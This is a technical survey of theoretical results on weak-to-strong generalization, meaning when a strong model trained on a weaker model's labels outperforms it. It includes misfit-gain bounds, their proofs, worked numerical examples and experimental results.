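# Theoretical analyses of weak-to-strong generalization

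## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a strong model, when trained only on a weaker model's labels, to become more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon and introduced its standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Since 2024, theorists have tried to determine when the improvement must occur, how large it can be, and when the strong model merely repeats the weaker model's mistakes.

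Developers steer language models largely by human judgement. People rate a model's answers, and training reinforces the answers they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, worried that people would probably be unable to do this for a million lines of intricate code written by a superhuman system. Nobody had such a system to experiment on in 2023, so the team used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. They also listed shortcomings of this analogy.

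The student is a more capable model trained on answers from the teacher, a less capable model or person. These answers are called weak labels or pseudolabels, and any of them may be wrong.

### The experiment and its measure

The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on the true labels of some task. (Fine-tuning means further training, on a specific task, of a model that has already learned from a large body of general data.) This model is the teacher, and it then labels a fresh set of examples.
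2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those weak labels alone. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on true labels instead. Its score is the ceiling: roughly, what the student could do with perfect supervision.

For the language tasks, the team split each dataset in half, trained the teacher on one half and had it label the other. Without the split, the teacher's labels would partly have repeated the true labels it was trained on. All the models came from the GPT-4 family and shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset, but the amount of computing power used to pretrain them spanned seven orders of magnitude.

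To score the outcome, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling, which gives it a score of 0.5. A score of 1 means that weak labels worked as well as true ones, 0 means that the student only matched its teacher, and a negative score means that it did worse.

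The gain is the teacher's error minus the student's. In the example it is 40% − 25%, or 15 percentage points. The two measures can rank the same cases differently, as they did in a smaller image experiment by Burns and colleagues. The teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier, and the students were simple classifiers built on two networks that had learned from images without labels.

| Student | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling | Gain | Gap recovered |
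|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 0.42 |

The second network improved on the teacher by almost twice as much as the first but recovered a smaller share of the gap, because its ceiling was much higher. "Half the gap" therefore means little without the size of the gap. Calculating the ceiling also requires true labels, which researchers have in an experiment but would not have for a task that no human can judge.

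### How much the students recovered

Plain fine-tuning of GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language datasets, all recast as yes-or-no questions. The share recovered grew with the size of both the teacher and the student.

Adding a confidence term to the training objective raised the share recovered further for large students. The term blends the teacher's label with the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no, so training penalizes the student less for disagreeing firmly with its teacher. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The 25% is the matching baseline for the 80%, though people often quote the 80% next to the "about half" above. For smaller students, training with the term did slightly worse than plain training.

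Results were weaker on the other two tasks. In chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing, though students close in size to their teachers could recover more than 40%. For a given teacher, larger students recovered less, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks. The third task, reward modelling, was to predict which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. This task is the closest to how developers train assistants, and students usually recovered only about 10% on it.

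Those results are from 2023. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported results on a chat-preference task with much smaller models in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand and recovered at best 0.23 of the gap. A team of nine AI agents then found a method that recovered 0.97. Most of the methods in the paper use the strong model's own predictions or internal features in addition to the weak labels, so the 0.97 result is little evidence of how well training on weak labels alone works. When the researchers applied one of the better methods to a production model, the score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

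The variation in these results matters more for theory than any single figure. Nearly the same training method recovered half of the gap on one task and almost none on another, so the gain must depend on the particular combination of task, teacher and student.

### Why the student does not simply copy

Plain training pushes the student only to match the weak labels. A student that matched its teacher on every input would repeat every mistake and recover none of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues expected this outcome for plain training on unlimited data.

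To beat its teacher, a student has to disagree with it, mostly on questions the teacher got wrong. Suppose the teacher gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A student reaches 75 if it corrects 20 of the teacher's 40 mistakes and spoils 5 of its 60 correct answers. But the student can't tell from the labels alone which ones are mistakes. In practice, students correct only some of them. In the plain runs of Burns and colleagues, students often agreed with the teacher on a larger share of questions than the teacher got right, so they must have copied some of its errors.

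For a student to outperform its teacher, something has to keep it from reproducing the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups the existing explanations. In some, the student has greater capacity than the teacher. Others rely on heavier regularization, meaning anything in training that favours simpler or smaller solutions over an exact fit, or on early stopping, which ends training before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. The paper studies a student with none of these advantages. In one of its settings, teacher and student are linear models of the same kind, and the student trains until it fits all of its labels exactly. With only *m* labels, the student's solution is confined to an *m*-dimensional part of the space of possible models, so it cannot fully reproduce the teacher. The student can therefore fit its training labels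 perfectly and still outperform the teacher, which it could not do if it matched the teacher on all inputs.

It is odd that greater capacity would help a student outperform its teacher, since a larger model should be better at imitating the teacher, mistakes included. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers an intuition that partly explains this: the student improves on the teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. Whether that condition holds depends on which functions the student can learn and on the data it learns from.

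### Hypothesis class, representation and error

The hypothesis class is the set of functions the student can learn during training. If training adjusts only a final linear layer, the class is the set of functions that layer can compute from its inputs. These inputs, called the representation, are the features a pretrained model computes from a raw example.

A toy example from Lang and colleagues shows why both matter. The task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The teacher is a crude rule that labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative, and leaves the rest unlabeled. The first student is a classifier that weighs individual words. It can fit the weak labels perfectly by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. The student then copies the rule exactly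 and does not improve on the teacher.

A linear classifier can instead use SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a passage into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, in place of word counts. Trained on the same labels, this student improves on the rule where the rule applies, which Lang and colleagues call pseudolabel correction. It also does reasonably well on the reviews that the rule left unlabelled, which they call coverage expansion. In this representation, a review that says "incredible" sarcastically can lie close to other hostile reviews, so a linear classifier has trouble separating it from them.

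Theorems about the gain also differ in the error they bound. Classification error is the share of inputs the model labels incorrectly. Squared error, which applies when the output is a number, is the squared difference between the output and the true value, averaged over inputs. Much of the theory uses squared error because the algebra is easier, but practitioners mostly care about classification.

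A student can improve on its teacher in squared error without improving in classification accuracy, or the reverse. Suppose two examples both have the true value 1, and any output above 0.5 counts as a "yes". A teacher that outputs 0.51 on both has a mean squared error of 0.24 and classifies both correctly. A student that outputs 0.49 and 1.0 has a mean squared error of 0.13 but misclassifies the first example.

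### Precursors in co-training and self-training

Learning theory had met something close to this problem 25 years earlier. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, studied examples that come with two separate "views", such as the words on a web page and the words in the links that point to it. One classifier reads the links and labels pages for another, which reads the page text. Blum and Mitchell proved that if the two views are statistically independent once the true label is known, even a barely useful first classifier is enough to reach arbitrarily high accuracy from unlabelled pages. (The proof also needs a task that one can learn despite random label errors.)

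The proof relies on the fact that, among pages that really are course home pages, the link-reader's mistakes are unrelated to the page's text. The page-reader therefore can't learn to predict those mistakes from the text, and with enough data they average out. In an experiment that began with only 12 labelled pages, a version of the method in which the two classifiers label pages for each other cut the page-reader's error from 12.9% to 6.2%.

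Independence is a strong assumption, and Blum and Mitchell themselves remarked that their theorem could be read as showing how implausible it is. *Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) replaced it with a much weaker condition called expansion. Roughly, any set of examples a classifier is already confident about must have enough connections to examples outside the set. But the paper also assumes that classifiers are never both confident and wrong, and few weak teachers meet that requirement.

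In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) bounded the error of a student trained on labels that may be wrong. In self-training, a model learns from the labels of an earlier model, usually one of similar strength. The paper assumes that small sets of same-class examples have neighbourhoods at least *c* times their own size, with *c* above 3, and that examples of different classes are seldom neighbours. A student that fits the teacher's labels and gives neighbouring inputs the same answer then has an error of at most 2/(*c* − 1) times the teacher's, plus a small term for overlap between the classes. At *c* = 5, the bound is half the teacher's error plus the overlap term, provided the teacher is wrong on no more than a fifth of any class. Plain fine-tuning has no term that enforces agreement between neighbours. Burns and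 colleagues added one, using rephrased inputs as the neighbours, but saw no improvement on a selection of language datasets.

### Why random noise is the wrong model

A larger literature treats wrong labels as random noise, with encouraging results. Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, assumed that labels flip independently at random, at a rate that depends only on the class. Their methods stayed above 88% accuracy on a synthetic dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) lets the flip rate vary between inputs and proves that a method that converges to the best classifier for the noisy labels also converges to the best one for the true labels. When the rate is below one half everywhere, this is because each input's most likely label is still the correct one.

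Weak labels violate that last condition. Lang and colleagues point out that a teacher model is a fixed function of its input. It gives the same review the same label every time, so the chance of a wrong label is 0 on some inputs and 1 on others. Where the teacher is wrong, more data only reinforces the mistake. The student also reads the same text as the teacher, so it lacks the separate view that protected Blum and Mitchell's second classifier.

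Older theory of learning from crude rules did not explain how a student could outperform its teacher either. Lang and colleagues calculated one such bound, by Fu and colleagues, for the film-review example. When the teacher is wrong on 10% of the reviews it labels, the upper bound on the student's error on those same reviews is 36%, which is too loose to predict an improvement over the teacher.

Label noise also limits what any theory can guarantee here. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, proved that when errors depend on the input as well as the label, learning from the noisy labels alone is impossible in general. Learning then requires either some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

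### What a guarantee has to settle

A theorem about weak-to-strong generalization may address whether the student improves on the teacher, meaning that its error is strictly lower, and how large the gain is. A result on one of these questions can leave the other open. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) treats them separately, using a strict inequality to define a gain and the performance gap recovered to measure its size.

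The third question is which measurable quantities the gain can be derived from. Measuring how often the student and teacher disagree requires no true labels. Measuring the teacher's error rate requires at least a sample of them, and measuring the ceiling requires enough to train on.

The last question is what the theorem assumes, and whether someone with a particular teacher, student and task could detect a false assumption.

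## Estimating the gain from the student's disagreement with its teacher

The misfit is how far the student's outputs differ from the teacher's labels, measured in the training loss. Burns and colleagues had observed that students who disagreed more with their teachers tended to improve on them more. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for squared error:

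student error ≤ teacher error − misfit

The gain is then at least as large as the misfit. The theorem has three conditions:

- The student's hypothesis class is convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Training only a final linear layer on a fixed representation satisfies this, since an average of two linear functions is linear.
- The task is realizable: some function in the class gives the true answer on every input.
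- Training finds the function in the class with the smallest misfit over the whole distribution of inputs, rather than over one sample.

The theorem requires nothing of the teacher, which may make mistakes of any kind.

### The proof

Each function can be treated as a point in space, with the squared distance between two points equal to the mean squared difference between the two functions' outputs. If *T* is the teacher, *S* the student and *F* the target, then the teacher's error is ‖*T* − *F*‖², the student's error is ‖*S* − *F*‖² and the misfit is ‖*S* − *T*‖². Training projects the teacher onto the student's class of functions, which means that the student is the point in that class closest to the teacher.

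1. Go from the teacher to the target by way of the student, and expand the square:

   ‖*T* − *F*‖² = ‖*S* − *T*‖² + ‖*S* − *F*‖² + 2⟨*F* − *S*, *S* − *T*⟩

The angle brackets stand for the average, over inputs, of the product of the two functions inside them. In words, the teacher's error equals the misfit plus the student's error plus a cross term. The theorem follows if the cross term is not negative.

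2. Take a small step from the student towards the target, to the point *S* + *t*(*F* − *S*) with *t* between 0 and 1. The target belongs to the class because the task is realizable. The new point is a weighted average of student and target, so by convexity it belongs to the class too.

3. No point in the class is closer to the teacher than the student is. The new point therefore satisfies

   ‖*S* − *T*‖² + 2*t*⟨*F* − *S*, *S* − *T*⟩ + *t*²‖*F* − *S*‖² ≥ ‖*S* − *T*‖²

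4. Cancel ‖*S* − *T*‖² on both sides, divide by *t* and let *t* shrink to zero. What remains is 2⟨*F* − *S*, *S* − *T*⟩ ≥ 0, which is the cross term from the first step.

This is Pythagoras's theorem as an inequality, because the angle at the student between the teacher and the target is at least 90 degrees. If the student can learn every linear function of its representation, a step from the student directly away from the target also stays inside the class. The cross term must then be zero, so the gain equals the misfit.

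### An example and its reversal

Suppose each input contains two independent coin flips, *u* and *v*, each worth +1 or −1, and let (*a*, *b*) denote the function *au* + *bv*. Because *u* and *v* are orthonormal (each has a mean square of 1, and their product averages 0), the mean squared difference between two functions is the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. The student's representation contains only *u*, so the student can learn only functions of the form (*a*, 0).

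| Target | Teacher | Student | Teacher error | Misfit | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.4) | (0.7, 0) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.4) | (0.7, 0) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.16 |

If the target is at (1, 0) and the teacher is at (0.7, 0.4), the teacher's error is 0.3 along *u* and 0.4 along *v*. The student cannot represent *v*, so it drops the second error and keeps the first. A teacher at (0.5, 0) has the same total error, but all of it lies along *u*, so the student copies this teacher perfectly and gains nothing.

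If the target is instead (1, 0.4) and the teacher is the first one again, the student still drops the teacher's 0.4 along *v*, but this time the teacher was right about it. The misfit is still 0.16, but the student's error is now 0.16 higher than the teacher's. The inputs, weak labels and trained student are the same as in the first row, so nobody could tell the two cases apart without true labels. Misfit alone therefore can't establish the size or sign of the gain unless the task is realizable.

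Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive an exact formula that covers both cases. Call the teacher's label minus the student's output the residual. For a student that can learn every linear function of its representation,

gain = misfit − 2 × the average of (target × residual)

The residual is uncorrelated with everything the student can represent, so the second term is zero if the task is realizable. In the third row of the table, the average is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the gain is 0.16 − 0.32 = −0.16.

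Li and Cai also construct two situations with identical inputs, teachers and students. The misfit is 1 in both, but the gain is −1 in one and +3 in the other. They prove that any procedure that uses no true labels must get the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time in one of the two, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

Regularization can also turn the predicted gain into a loss, even when the student's class contains the target. Suppose the teacher and target are both (1, 0), so the teacher is perfect, and a penalty on large weights shrinks the student to (0.8, 0). The misfit is 0.04, and the student's error is higher than the teacher's by the same amount. The theorem's third condition fails because the student is no longer the closest point in its class to the teacher. Weight penalties and early stopping are routine, so this condition is easy to break by accident.

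### When the student can only approximate the task

Few real tasks are exactly realizable. Charikar and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem for a student whose class contains a function with some small error ε on the true task, and which trains on *n* weak labels instead of the whole distribution. If all outputs are bounded, then with high probability

student error ≤ teacher error − misfit + O(√ε) + O(*n*^(−1/4))

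The notation O(√ε) means "at most a constant times √ε". The constant in the last term depends on the complexity of the class and on how much certainty one wants.

The square root comes from the triangle inequality. The first proof still works if one replaces the target with the best function in the class, but one then has to convert errors against that function into errors against the true target. Distances obey the triangle inequality and squared distances don't, so each conversion adds a product of two distances, and one factor is √ε. With unlimited weak labels, the extra terms in the proof are

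2ε + 2√(ε × teacher error) + 2√(ε × *A*)

where *A* is the squared distance between the student and the best function in its class.

These terms can easily be larger than the gain. If the target is at (1, 0.1) and the teacher stays at (0.7, 0.4), the best possible student is (1, 0), with an error ε of only 0.01. The teacher's error is 0.18, the misfit is 0.16 and the student's error is 0.10, so the student improves on the teacher by 0.08. But the extra terms add up to 0.02 + 0.085 + 0.06 = 0.165, so the theorem guarantees only that the student's error is below about 0.185, which is worse than the teacher's.

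For students that train a linear layer, Li and Cai have a sharper result. If the best function in the class has an error of at most ε, the gain must lie within 2√(ε × misfit) of the misfit. In the same example, the gain is between 0.08 and 0.24, which establishes an improvement. The gain is certainly positive if the misfit is more than four times ε. With the target at (1, 0.4), ε is 0.16, so the misfit would have to exceed 0.64 to guarantee a gain.

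The finite-sample term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels. Charikar and colleagues derive it by chaining standard worst-case arguments, and their experiments with 2,000 labels per task came out far better than such a term would suggest.

### Tests on synthetic tasks and molecules

In the synthetic experiments, a random five-layer network computed 16 features from 8 input numbers, and each task was a random linear function of those features. The teacher's representation was a two-layer network and the student's was an eight-layer network, both pretrained on 10 such tasks with 2,000 examples each. For each of 100 new tasks, Charikar and colleagues fitted a linear layer on the teacher's representation with true labels and another on the student's with the teacher's labels. The gain on each task was almost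 equal to the misfit.

The match between misfit and gain was expected when the student had the target's own features, since the class is then linear and the task realizable. But the match also held when the student had to learn its features, and when a nonlinear function after the final layer made the class non-convex. Convexity and realizability are sufficient conditions, but misfit can track the gain without them.

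The tests on real data used MolBERT, a language model for molecules, as the student. The teachers were much smaller networks, with two layers and hidden sizes from 8 to 96, and every model predicted physical properties such as solubility. From the theorem, Charikar and colleagues derived a rule for choosing among students that had learned from different teachers: subtract the misfit from the teacher's error and pick the student with the lowest result. On Lipop, a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the results averaged over three splits of the data were:

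| Teacher's hidden size | Teacher error − misfit | Actual student error | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 | 0.174 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 | 0.156 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 | 0.087 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 | 0.082 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 | 0.068 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 | 0.044 |

The rule picked the best student, but the middle column failed as a bound on the error. In every row, the actual error was higher than the estimate, so the gain was smaller than the misfit. The gap between actual and estimated error was largest for the teacher that the rule selected. This should be expected whenever misfit overstates some gains more than others, because choosing the lowest estimated error tends to select the teacher whose gain is most overstated.

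The results on the other two datasets fit the theorem less well. On ESOL, a dataset on solubility in water, the rule again found the best student, but teacher error minus misfit was negative for four of the eight teachers. A squared error cannot be negative, so these figures alone show that a condition of the theorem had failed. On FreeSolv, the rule chose a student with an error of 5.00 when another had an error of 3.84, although the figures varied a lot between splits.

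The rule also has a practical drawback. Anyone with the true labels needed to compute the teacher's error can test the students on them directly. It helps mainly when the teacher's error is already known from earlier work. (Whether a teacher's accuracy is even the right thing to look at depends on which of its errors the student inherits.)

Charikar and colleagues also produced the sign reversal in trained networks. They first swapped the roles so that the better network taught the worse one. The plot of gain against misfit became a mirror image of the original, with misfit now matched by an equal loss instead of a gain. They then restored the original roles but cut pretraining to 5 tasks with 250 examples each, and the plot again looked like the mirror image. With so little data, the two-layer network had learned better features than the eight-layer one, so the nominally strong student was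 the weaker model. They concluded that "strong" should refer to the quality of a model's representation, not its size.

### From squared error to classification

For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy. It penalizes a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Up to a constant that no model can change, cross-entropy is the same as the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a yes-or-no question with probabilities *p* and *q* of "yes",

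KL(*p*‖*q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to this loss and many others, using Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence is how far a strictly convex function lies above its tangent at *y*, measured at *x*. The square function gives the squared distance, and another choice of function gives the KL divergence. A version of Pythagoras's inequality holds for every Bregman divergence for projections onto a convex set. So if the task is realizable, the student's loss is again at most the teacher's loss minus the misfit.

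For this extension, the theorem requires training that minimizes KL(student‖teacher), called the reverse KL divergence. Ordinary training minimizes KL(teacher‖student), which generally has a different value. For example, if the student assigns probability 0.9 to one of two labels and the teacher assigns it 0.6, the reverse KL divergence is 0.23 and KL(teacher‖student) is 0.31.

The convexity assumption is also a problem, because standard classifiers do not form a convex set even when only a linear layer is trained. Such a classifier passes the linear layer's output through an S-shaped curve to turn it into a probability. The average of two such curves that rise at different places climbs in two steps, which no single curve of this kind can do. Mulgund and Pabbaraju deal with this by training a weighted average of *k* classifiers on the same representation. Their guarantee then holds up to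 an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*, or √(*c*/*k*) with *c* classes, as long as regularization keeps the predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1. With 100 classifiers on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, √(*c*/*k*) is about 3, so the bound is weak.

The guarantee concerns the loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that it implies nothing about accuracy, although the two usually move together.

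The method was tested on four language datasets, with GPT-2 as the teacher and three larger versions of it as students, and on two image datasets, with AlexNet as the teacher. On the language datasets, every student had a lower loss than its teacher, and larger students had more misfit and lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, so the inequality did not hold.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju attributed this largely to a failure of the realizability assumption, since even students trained on true labels still had a substantial loss. To check, they replaced the true labels with the predictions of the best strong model and measured every loss against those. The target then belonged to the student's class by construction, and misfit and gain agreed much better. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't make the guarantee hold for the true labels. The check also requires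 true labels to train the best strong model.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, proved the same inequality for reverse KL independently, under the same conditions. They also give an identity that requires no conditions. When each input has one correct class, it reduces to

gain in cross-entropy = the average of log(student's probability for the correct class / teacher's probability for it)

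The formula shows that the gain depends on whether the student moved towards the correct class, while misfit measures only how far it moved from the teacher's probabilities.

### Removing convexity by averaging over teachers

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, dropped both convexity and realizability. They consider many possible teachers instead of one. A teacher trained on a different sample of data would have come out somewhat different, and so would its student. Averaged over all these possibilities,

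student error ≤ teacher error − misfit + residual term

For squared error, the residual term is twice the square root of the student's error, multiplied by the typical distance between the student and its "posterior mean teacher", the average of all the teachers that could have produced that student. If the student matches this average, the residual term is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

The gain arises for the same reason that averaging opinions helps. Suppose ten teachers make partly different mistakes. Averaging their predictions cancels some of these differences, so the average prediction has a lower squared error than the teachers have on average. A student that ends up close to this average benefits too, even though it saw only one teacher's labels. Mistakes that all the teachers share remain.

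The theorem is still subject to the sign reversal, which is absorbed into its residual term. In the earlier example, the teacher is fixed at (0.7, 0.4) and the target is at (1, 0). With only one possible teacher, the posterior mean teacher is that teacher, and the typical distance is √0.16 = 0.4. The residual term is therefore 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the bound on the student's error is 0.25 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.33. This is higher than the teacher's error of 0.25, so the bound doesn't show any improvement, although the student's error actually falls to 0.09. The original theorem gives 0.09 exactly. Removing its assumptions made the inequality true in more cases, but uninformative in some where the original was sharp.

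The estimate is useful when the residual term is small, which Xu and colleagues prove for one model. The teacher is linear, with weights that vary randomly around a mean with variance *B*. The student is a very wide network in which training adjusts only the last layer, with a penalty on large weights. The number of weak labels is γ times the number of input dimensions, with γ below 1. As the student grows, the residual term goes to zero and the misfit approaches *B*(1 − γ). For example, with half as many labels as dimensions, the student removes half of the teacher's random variation.

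However, the model is favourable to the student, because the mean of the teacher's weights has a bounded length while the random part grows with the number of dimensions. In the limit, nearly all of the teacher's output is random variation. Enlarging the student in this model makes an improvement more certain but not larger, because the misfit falls towards *B*(1 − γ) from above.

Nobody can compute the posterior mean teacher in practice. To approximate it, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of the same small model on separate portions of the data and averaged their predictions. Students trained on the averaged labels had a lower loss than students of a single teacher, mostly because the variance fell. But most of the loss was bias, which averaging does not reduce, so the mechanism in the theorem accounts for only some of what a student could gain on these tasks.

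For classification, their analysis also favours reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of student and teacher in the usual loss. Reverse cross-entropy gave higher accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy for all six pairs of teacher and student on a dataset about helpful replies, but lower accuracy for five of the six on one about harmless replies. Losses that combine the two did better. With Qwen-7B teaching Qwen-14B, one of them raised accuracy on the helpfulness data from 67.9% to 70.9%.

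### Bounds in both directions, and calibration

All the results so far say when misfit guarantees a gain. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked instead how far the student's loss can be from the teacher's in either direction. For KL divergence they proved that

|student loss − teacher loss| ≤ *C* × √misfit

The misfit that ordinary training minimizes also caps the gain in this bound. The bound requires only that every predicted probability stay above some minimum γ, without assuming convexity or realizability.

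The constant *C* = (√2/γ) × log(1/γ) makes the bound hard to use for anything more precise. If no predicted probability falls below 1% (γ = 0.01), *C* is about 650, while the loss itself cannot exceed 4.6. The bound is then informative only when the misfit is below about 0.00005.

Their result on calibration has no such constant. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Yao and colleagues measure calibration error on a scale from 0 to 2 and prove that the student's error differs from the teacher's by at most 2√(1 − exp(−misfit)). A misfit of 0.01 allows a difference of up to 0.2. A student that closely imitates its teacher will therefore be about as overconfident or underconfident as the teacher, however capable the student is.

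In experiments on a dataset of harmless and harmful replies, training for more epochs brought students closer to their teachers and lowered the students' accuracy. GPT-2-XL, the largest student in its series, ended up less accurate than its teacher, which scored 90.95%. The bound allows this because it is symmetric. A small misfit rules out both a large gain and a large drop, but does not determine whether the student does better or worse than its teacher.

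### What one can learn without true labels

A practitioner with only weak labels can measure the misfit, preferably on inputs that the student did not train on. For squared error, the square roots of the student's and teacher's errors differ by at most the square root of the misfit, with no further assumptions needed. A small misfit therefore means that the student is at most slightly better or worse than its teacher.

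Practitioners can also check some of the conditions. Whether the class is convex depends on which layers they train and on the loss. Training longer or using a fresh sample of weak labels can help them judge whether training has come close to the smallest possible misfit. With several teachers, they can measure how much the teachers vary, although agreement among the teachers doesn't reveal the errors they share.

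Realizability is different because it concerns the true task. A large misfit may mean that the student cannot reproduce the teacher's mistakes, or that it cannot represent what the teacher got right, as happened to the eight-layer network with too little pretraining. The weak labels look the same in both cases. Treating misfit as gain therefore assumes that the student's representation is good enough for the task, and evidence for that has to come from something other than the weak labels.

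An estimate of ε could come from a similar task for which true labels exist. Suppose that the strong model, trained on true labels there, reaches a mean squared error of 0.02. If the new task is no harder for the model, and training fits an unregularized linear layer, the rule of four times ε applies, and a misfit above 0.08 implies a gain. However, a practitioner would need true labels for the new task to check that it is no harder.

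A modest number of true labels on the task itself is better evidence, where someone can supply them. For squared error, every term in Li and Cai's formula comes from unlabelled data except the average of target times residual. That average can be estimated by taking the mean, over the labelled inputs, of the true label times the gap between teacher and student. The number of labels required grows with the inverse square of the gain to be detected, so establishing the sign of a gain half as large takes about four times as many labels.

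In simulations, Li and Cai counted the labels needed to get the signs of several gains right with at most a 10% chance of any mistake. When all the comparisons depended on the same unknown average, about 100 labels were enough for either 2 or 256 comparisons. When each comparison depended on a different unknown average, 2 comparisons required 175 labels and 256 required 749.

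## Checking whether mislabelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours

The misfit theorems bound the student's loss, and most of them assume that the student can represent the true task (realizability). Lang and colleagues bound classification error instead. They replace realizability with the assumption that inputs the teacher labelled wrongly have close neighbours it labelled correctly. A student that treats neighbours alike then has trouble learning the wrong labels.

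### The film-review experiment

The toy example of the two keywords was also a real experiment, on a standard set of 50,000 reviews from the film website IMDb. When both keywords occur in a review, the rule goes by the more frequent one and leaves ties unlabelled. It labels only about 6% of the reviews. These are the accuracies of the rule and the two students, in percent:

| | All reviews | Negative, labelled by rule | Positive, labelled by rule | Negative, unlabelled | Positive, unlabelled |
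|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | – | 89.5 | 67.1 | – | – |
| Word-counting student | 50.1 | 89.5 | 67.1 | 100 | 0 |
| SentenceBERT student | 81.8 | 95.5 | 69.1 | 85.8 | 74.9 |

The word-counting student reproduced the rule exactly and called all other reviews negative. Yet the same kind of classifier reached 84.9% when trained on true labels, compared with 89.4% for SentenceBERT. Both students could therefore have learned the task about equally well, but they handled wrong labels differently.

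### Neighbourhood, robustness and expansion

Lang and colleagues describe that difference with these terms:

- The **neighbourhood** of an input is the set of inputs that count as similar to it. For text, it could be all fluent paraphrases, or all passages whose representations lie within a certain distance. The theorems allow any choice as long as it is mutual, so that if one input is a neighbour of another, the reverse also holds.
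- A student is **robust** at an input if it gives the same label to that input and to all of its neighbours.
- **Expansion** measures how well two groups of examples connect. Take all examples of one true class that the teacher labelled, and split them into correctly and wrongly labelled ones. Expansion is *c* if any large enough set of correctly labelled examples has neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones, and the share of the wrongly labelled group that it reaches is at least *c* times its own share of the correctly labelled group.

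If *c* = 0.3, a set containing 80% of the correctly labelled negative reviews must neighbour at least 24% of the mislabelled negative reviews. A set is "large enough" if it contains more than some cut-off share *q* of the correctly labelled examples. The condition only has to hold for sets made up of the examples on which some student in the hypothesis class is both right and robust.

Wider neighbourhoods connect more examples, which raises expansion, but they make it harder for a student to be robust. If the neighbourhoods are so wide that they mix positive and negative reviews, even a perfect student is not robust.

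### Why a robust student has trouble with wrong labels

The rule gives a positive label to a negative review that calls watching the film "an incredible burden". If the writer had put "horrible burden", the rule would have labelled the review negative, although the meaning is nearly the same. A student that gives both versions the same label must contradict the rule on one of them. It can label both positive, which repeats the rule's mistake and adds a new one, or label both negative, which corrects the mistake.

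With a single pair like this, either answer disagrees with one weak label. But if most of the reviews in the neighbourhood have correct labels, reproducing the wrong label creates more disagreements than correcting it, so training favours the correction. This doesn't apply to the word-counting student, because its answer flips when "incredible" becomes "horrible".

To turn this into a bound, let *a* be the teacher's error rate on the labelled examples of one true class, *d* the share of those examples on which the student disagrees with the weak label, and *u* the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student corrects. With two possible labels, every disagreement either corrects a mistake or spoils a correct answer. Corrections make up *au* of the examples, so spoiled answers make up *d* − *au*. The student's errors are the spoiled answers plus the mistakes it left uncorrected:

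student error = (*d* − *au*) + *a*(1 − *u*) = *d* + *a*(1 − 2*u*)

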